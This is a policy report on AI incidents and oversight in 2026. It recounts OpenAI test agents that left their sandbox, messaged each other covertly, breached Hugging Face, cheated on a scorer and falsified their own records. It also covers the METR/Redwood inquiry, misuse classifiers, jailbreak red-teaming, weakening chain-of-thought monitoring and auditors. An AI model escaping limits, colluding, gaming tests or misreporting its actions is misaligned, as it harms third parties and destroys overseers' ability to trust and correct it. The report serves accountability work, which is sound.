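In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left the environment they were allowed to use and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving three times in the previous seven weeks. Even so, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible.

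### From the first warning to the full reports

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face.

| Date | Days from the start of the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 46 before | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
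| 27 June | 14 before | A security alert leads staff to a test of hacking skills, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | 6 before | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | 4 before | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 13 July | 2 after | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | 5 after | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | 8 after | A new alert sounds at OpenAI |
| 20 July | 9 after | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
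| 21 July | 10 after | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | 46 after | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports |

OpenAI took nine days to detect the intrusion. The underlying problem, agents evading their limits, went on for much longer. It was first seen in late May, 55 days before the discovery on 20 July.

On 27 June the responders found that agents were using a shared piece of software to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the software and it went down. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it, so they rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered, although responders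 had seen them eight days earlier. As at Davis-Besse, people saw the symptoms and treated each one as a repair.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

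The alert two days later concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI found out partly by luck, because the alert might not have sounded if agents had left its network alone. Hugging Face might have traced the server name to OpenAI anyway, but it is hard to say how soon.

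OpenAI told the public quickly, a day after making the link, but later had to clarify its account. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as a "pre-release model". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The full report came 36 days after the first disclosure. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, 13 days after its first disclosure.

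### Why it matters that OpenAI never planned to release the model

The outside investigators estimated that the research prototype powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, powered the other 5%.

Many product rules start to apply when a company puts something on the market. A developer might have to test a model before selling it, monitor it afterwards and report incidents involving customers. These duties would not cover a model that stays inside the company, however capable it is. OpenAI's prototype had not been released, but it harmed Hugging Face because OpenAI had given it tools in an environment that turned out to have a way out. OpenAI had also turned off some of its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An unreleased model may therefore be more dangerous during testing than a released one is in ordinary use.

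The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, has the same gap. The bill names the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger and would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only a short list of events, and only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a structured test, so the bill probably would not have required OpenAI to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the sponsors may not have had this kind of event in mind when they wrote the exception.

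Agents had misbehaved inside AI developers before. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published a review of the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

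### Monitoring models in tests and internal use

OpenAI already had software that read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. But it ran this software mostly on the coding agents its employees used, and much less on research tests. The alerts in June and July came from ordinary security tools, which detect unusual network traffic and logins but show little about what an agent is trying to do.

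Since then OpenAI has extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every internal use of models with access to tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

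OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so detecting it is an easy test of those methods. An extra day's warning would also have been less useful than the warnings OpenAI already had, because staff received an alert 14 days before the intrusion and decided to carry on. The new rule that staff must pause unless they can rule out a problem therefore seems more useful than the extra day's warning.

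OpenAI also had older evidence that nobody had put together. After the incident, it searched the records of millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had both become more common during the training that produced the prototype. In some cases the training process had rewarded this behaviour. Similarly, before the collision near Reagan National Airport, the FAA had years of radar data but had not counted the close passes.

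OpenAI said in July that its new restrictions on tests would slow its research, but it did not say by how much.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms for an outside inquiry with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried it out. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an unusually open account of how they worked and what they could not check.

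OpenAI first invited them for two days, but they spent six days on its premises over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but they accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They mostly failed to find it. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages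 to an agent in the transcripts.

The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what the agent had done. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, and the falsification seemed intended to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out falsification that was too good for them to detect. Unlike these agents, an aircraft cannot edit its own record, which is part of why flight recorders are useful.

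The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). If the average was two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for each transcript and some 65 years of full-time work for all of them. So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

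With those cautions, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. The investigators also found between three and six agents that had thought of warning a human, but none did.

The inquiry also corrected the public explanation for the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass as honest work. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main motive. OpenAI's own report, published on the same day as the inquiry's, still described the agents as looking for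 solutions.

According to both reports, the agents first turned to cheating because some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

### How the inquiry compares with an air accident investigation

| | Air accident investigators (NTSB) | METR and Redwood |
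|---|---|---|
| How the inquiry starts | The law requires the operator to notify them immediately | OpenAI invited them and agreed terms eight days after its disclosure |
| Access to evidence | The operator must preserve it, and they can issue subpoenas | They could ask for data, but OpenAI decided what to provide |
| Examining the machine | They take charge of the wreckage | They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
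| Scope | The sequence of events and the probable cause | Seven questions, over dates that OpenAI set |
| The company's role | Helps gather facts but takes no part in the analysis | Supplied the facts, commented on drafts and could remove non-public information |
| Time | 12 to 24 months | 28 days from agreement to publication |
| Recommendations | They can make them but cannot enforce them | OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope |

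METR and Redwood were better placed than air accident investigators in a few respects. They could read the reasoning the agents wrote down while working, whereas an air accident investigator has to infer a pilot's reasoning from voices and control movements. METR and Redwood also published much sooner.

The most important difference is that OpenAI could have refused the investigation. An airline cannot choose whether a crash is investigated, which documents the inquiry covers or which week it examines. Companies may check drafts of the NTSB's factual reports for accuracy, but the METR and Redwood team also changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of its draft after hearing from OpenAI.

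The investigators' one form of leverage was their freedom to describe the limits of their access. In early August they asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could say what was missing. OpenAI accepted at first, because collecting the data would take too long. It supplied most of what they wanted only after their second draft warned that they might be missing important events. This worked because OpenAI evidently cared how complete the report looked, and a company that cared less could have accepted the caveat.

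### Critics and replies

Complaints about secrecy began within days. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to let the industry study the details of the attack and to provide $100 million in computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

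The August reports answered some of this, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's. It included no code and left out the more alarming agent messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference in early August. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of the missing information. They quoted many messages and reported that the instructions had clearly told agents to solve each task by one specified method.

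A more serious objection is that the inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's conduct. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, its handling of the warnings, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July, and nearly all their evidence was from 7 July onwards. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within that period, but none of the seven questions covered it. OpenAI's report mentions the decision in one sentence and gives no reason for it. An air accident investigator would have wanted to know who made the decision, what they knew and whether anyone objected.

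The inquiry also fell short of a standard that METR had proposed the day before it agreed terms. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The team got interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. This was a narrower investigation, which METR had accepted could establish basic facts sooner than a full one that might take months.

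Critics can also point to a footnote about the investigators' own incentives. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. The investigators say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would feel much less of it.

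OpenAI said it made many of its redactions to protect intellectual property. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, and a committee of its foundation's board oversaw the review. These checks may be useful, but the people doing them answer to OpenAI. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still examining how it handles such incidents.

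The inquiry's account of what the agents did is probably reliable in outline, because it includes much that was embarrassing for OpenAI and the investigators tested how complete their data was. The account provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's safety management was adequate.

### How quickly developers disclosed other incidents in 2026

Three other cases from 2026 had slower disclosures. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model looking into public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI itself had noticed the breach about a month before that, so it took roughly 54 days to detect the breach and another 30 to decide to tell the agency.

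The government told the Australian public about it on 24 September, after another 14 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long. The government may have caused part of that 14-day delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

Australia and OpenAI also disagreed about what had happened. OpenAI said its model had seen aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both said there was no sign that the model had reached patients' records. An earlier report might have made the dispute easier to settle, because logs are more likely to survive a few days than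 three months.

Anthropic took longer still to disclose its model's visa applications, at least the first one. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had made the episode public by 10 October, more than four months after the first application and about six to ten weeks after the others. Anthropic seems to have noticed the applications before the State Department did. An official who receives an incomplete form has no particular reason to suspect an AI test, so the victim of such an incident may be unable to report it. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). That should prevent similar accidents in those tests, but it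 also makes them less like real use.

Google took nearly two months to disclose Gemini's break-ins, and it is unclear whether Google, the laboratory running the test or one of the three companies noticed them first.

Hugging Face is the only victim in these cases known to have noticed before the developer did. It is a technology company with its own security team, and the attack on it was large and conspicuous. OpenAI disclosed its part within a day of discovering it, when Hugging Face was already looking for the attacker and had told the FBI. It waited a month to disclose the Medicare portal incident, which nobody outside the company seems to have known about. This difference fits the argument that developers report sooner when they expect someone else to find out, though the Hugging Face breach was also far more serious, which may explain part of it.

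## Live monitoring by AI developers

A developer can disclose an incident only if it knows about it. On its own service, it learns of incidents mainly through live monitoring. Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous weapons advice, which takes about 1% more computing. But seriously harmful conversations are so rare that even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. A developer also sees little of what people do with its models on other companies' computers.

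### From the first check to a ban

The fastest checks run while the user waits for an answer. A classifier, usually a small AI model, sorts text as harmful or harmless. It can check the user's message, the answer or both. If it finds harmful text, the service can refuse to answer or stop an answer partway through. Developers build classifiers for particular dangers. Anthropic's classifiers detect text that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind screens its Gemini model for assistance with cyberattacks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI processors.

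Developers also run slower checks after the fast ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers pass flagged conversations to classifiers that need more time and computing, and periodically search stored logs for problems the fast checks missed. The developer can then look at everything an account has done, which helps because many harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Similarly, an airline may need data from many flights to find a badly designed approach.

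Developers can't anticipate every danger, so they also need to know how people use their models in general. To learn this without reading private conversations, a developer can have a model describe each conversation in a sentence that leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few people, and staff read only descriptions of the remaining groups. Anthropic's Clio works roughly like this. The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare harms. For example, if the software discarded groups of fewer than 50 people, staff would not see a fault that hurt 30.

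The most important thing to monitor in an AI agent is its actions, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI now runs such checks whenever its Astra model uses tools for outside customers.

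Human investigators get involved near the end of the monitoring process. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts involved, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share the findings with governments and other companies. Banned users may sign up again. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in Cambodia in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

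### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and 1,000 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. This sounds accurate, but it produces 900 true alarms and about a million false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of conversations that are harmful (here one in a million), s is the share of those that the classifier catches (0.9), and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags (0.001). The result is about 0.0009, or one real alarm in every 1,100. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would need about 167,000 hours a day, which is the work of more than 20,000 people.

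Catching every harmful conversation would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the 999,999,000 harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless conversations.

Filtering the alarms through a second classifier is more practical. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones, 810 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain each day, so nearly half are true. Reviewing them all takes about 300 hours a day, or 38 people working eight hours each. Together, the two classifiers miss 190 harmful conversations a day.

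This calculation optimistically assumes that the second classifier does as well on the first one's mistakes as on ordinary conversations. Both may well misclassify a conversation with a toxicology student or a crime novelist. If the second classifier kept 1% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, reviewers would face 10,000 of them, and the work would take about 1,800 hours a day. So it helps if the two checks work in different ways.

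The 190 missed conversations are hard to count because reviewers reading at random would have to read a million conversations, on average, before finding a harmful one. A developer can instead plant test conversations it knows are harmful and see how many the classifiers catch. But these tests cover only the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

### Computing cost, false refusals and speed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its first system used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

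The newer system starts with a probe. As a model writes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training and adds the results into a score. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's technical paper on the system, gives an example where a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm.

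If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the user's message and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, pairing them stopped more attacks than pairing two ordinary classifiers.

In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic treats these as refusals of harmless queries, which is reasonable when nearly all queries are harmless. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, according to the United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. For a service with a billion exchanges a day, these rates would mean 55 million second checks and 500,000 refusals. No company could have people review half a million cases a day,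 so the software has to refuse by itself. That is more tolerable than automatic bans would be, because a user who is wrongly refused usually loses one answer rather than their account.

Anthropic also paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of serious weaknesses they found. A serious weakness is a trick that got detailed answers to most of a set of questions about weapons.

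| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | Baseline |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | About 50% above the baseline |
| A cheap check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | About 80% below the single check |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | About 1% of the protected model's own computing |

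The savings are large and convincing, but the evidence that the last version is also the hardest to trick is weaker. If it were only as good as the version before it, testers would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. Nobody has yet found a trick that works on every question against the last version, but experts outside the paid programme found such tricks for the version before it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

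The 1% figure applies to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one. The figure also covers only one group of dangers. Reviewing agents' actions seems to cost more, since OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra uses significant computing power, though *Exstill* gives no number.

The probe also scores each token as the model writes it, so the system can stop a dangerous answer before the user has read it all. Finding a harmful project that runs over many conversations takes far longer.

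### A network of fake news sites

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local news outlets.

The operator registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. It used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted them, and more than 250 fake accounts posted comments.

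A request to rewrite a news story looks like ordinary editing, so a classifier that read one conversation at a time would have been unlikely to flag it. The pattern was visible only across many requests, which all specified the same rigid format, down to the number of links in each article. The sites also shared the same hosting. Investigators could therefore connect them all to one Claude account, which Anthropic then removed.

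Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the account or when it removed it. Based on the period the report covers, the removal came between about three months and just over a year after the operator registered the domains, though the operator may have started using Claude only after registering them. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build a real audience. Most of the articles did attract few readers, possibly because they were dull, but the network had already published almost 9,000 of them and was no longer at an early stage.

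Hackers leave developers much less time to respond. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got inside at least 14 of them. Throughout the campaign, the hacker used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which are the passwords that let software use Claude. The hacker rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own, and anyone who checked the accounts would have found legitimate customers.

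Other criminals in the report completed break-ins in two or three hours. At that speed, only automatic blocking can protect the first victims, though an investigation that takes weeks can still protect later ones.

Anthropic learns of some cases from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, led it to an account used to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the account and then built automated checks for similar behaviour.

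These reports can also reveal trends. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out attacks largely by themselves. By September 2026, it had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the reports do not show what share of misuse it catches.

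### What developers cannot see

Open-weight models are the largest gap in live monitoring, because their developers may see none of their use and have no accounts to ban. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They argue that reporting duties should extend to everyone in the supply chain, including companies that host models or build products on them.

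Other hosts could do their own monitoring. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of open-weight classifiers that any willing host could run, with a small one to check every request and a larger one for borderline cases. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways of overseeing AI while people use it and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial use. Their readiness depends on the host's cooperation, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a government that ran a model and was determined to avoid oversight.

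Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not keep their conversations. Classifiers can still check these conversations as they happen, but investigators cannot examine them afterwards. If the operator of the fake news sites had had such an agreement, Anthropic could not have compared months of prompts.

Much of the harm also happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic writes that its view of an influence operation "ends once it's live", and it relies on other companies' data and public reports after that. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Local people hired by the centre produced much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence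 ops that used ChatGPT*). ChatGPT's logs could therefore show only part of such an operation.

Automated monitoring also misses problems within a company's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI, in which 38.3% of the incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. Most of these incidents were probably technical faults, which software should detect more easily than harm to a person. Developers therefore still need to give users a good way to complain.

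### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and screening software reads all of it. Ansari points out that checking each query intrudes on users' privacy, unlike checking how a company trains a model, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

Developers can point out that reviewers read very few conversations: 1,810 out of a billion each day in the example above. But 1,000 of those are false alarms, so over a year reviewers would read about 365,000 private conversations that contained nothing seriously harmful.

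To protect privacy, developers can also remove names or look only at totals. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring of user data to require informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, but they cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Quickly deleting conversations protects users better, but it also destroys evidence that investigators need.

Neither reply addresses the risk that a monitoring system could later be used to look for other things. A classifier that detects weapons advice could be retrained to detect political dissent, and some governments would want that. A law could limit what developers may screen for, and developers could publish what they screen for and how many accounts they ban for each reason. A probe that looks for a few grave dangers and stores nothing unless it raises an alarm is much easier to defend than a permanent archive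 of everyone's conversations.

### Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring an agent requires evidence of what it is doing, and that evidence may be getting worse. In May 2026, AISI warned that AI systems could become harder to oversee, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing frontier models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

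OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about one source of evidence, models' written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion, since it relies on monitoring when it argues that its models are safe.

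These findings matter less for misuse by users, because a classifier can recognise a request for weapons advice without seeing the model's reasoning. For agents, they mean that a monitor that worked well on one model may work less well on the next, so developers need to retest it on each new model. A decline could be hard to notice, because reviewers would see fewer alarms and a manager might mistake that for a drop in harmful use. If each classifier in the earlier example caught 70% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, together they would find 490 a day instead of 810.

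### What companies disclose, and what governments could ask to see

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies, looking for descriptions of monitoring after release. The table shows how many companies described each practice.

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for reporting security flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
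| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Testing by simulated attack | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ways for employees to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs back to the model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

About half of the companies also described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Meta's framework was the least specific and did not clearly describe any of the practices in the table.

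The survey covers only what companies put in these documents, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's framework, for example, does not mention monitoring users, although the company regularly reports on users it has investigated and banned. Even a clear description does not show that the monitoring works. The survey is still good evidence that outsiders cannot compare companies' monitoring by reading their policies.

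The European Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they monitor the use of their models. A government that wanted to judge the answers could ask for:

- the products and customers that each check covers, and their share of all use;
- the number of alarms at each stage, how many of them people review, and how long that takes;
- the share of planted harmful conversations that the checks catch, measured again for each new model;
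- the time from first activity to detection, and from detection to a ban, in each serious case;
- the logs of serious incidents, including the model's version, the prompts, and the agent's actions and permissions.

Only the logs would contain users' conversations. The rest are figures and descriptions, which a developer could give the government without revealing any conversations.

The number of alarms alone would be a misleading way to compare companies, because a company that looks harder will find more and may appear to have more dangerous users. Carmakers' crash reports have the same problem. Results on planted conversations would be a fairer comparison, provided that every company faced similar tests and could not prepare for them.

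Governments could also monitor AI through the companies that rent out computing power. Ansari describes proposals for these companies to check who their customers are and keep records, as banks must. Such checks suit a customer who rents thousands of chips for months to train a model. They are harder to apply to ordinary use, where software may send a huge number of small requests on behalf of people the computing company doesn't know.

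## Inspectors and auditors inside AI companies

A developer that sends a government figures about its monitoring still decides what to count and how to describe it. Someone working inside the company could check what it reports. A company can hire an auditor, as six AI companies have promised the White House they will do by 31 December 2026. It can admit an outside evaluator by agreement, as Anthropic has done with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Or the law can give government inspectors a right to be there without the company's consent. Nuclear plants have resident inspectors of this kind, but AI developers do not yet. The European Commission can already evaluate models, and a draft US bill would put federal evaluators inside companies.

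### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies' pledges included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and at first it gave no dates.

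SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a set of deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

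The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. An auditor who starts in December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January. Since the standards are internal, a clean audit at one company could mean much less than at another. The list of commitments doesn't cover what an auditor may see, who receives the findings, or what happens if the auditor objects.

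White House officials think the companies are best able to work out such details. One official said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, approved of what companies were doing but objected that it depended only on their goodwill.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

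In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, access badges, and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the plan within hours, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). Ough also notes that OpenAI dissolved a much-publicised safety unit within a year of announcing it.

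On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The terms have varied between reviews. For a review published on 20 October, METR staff read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It allowed publication without redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

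METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further. It assessed how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. However, it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

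METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

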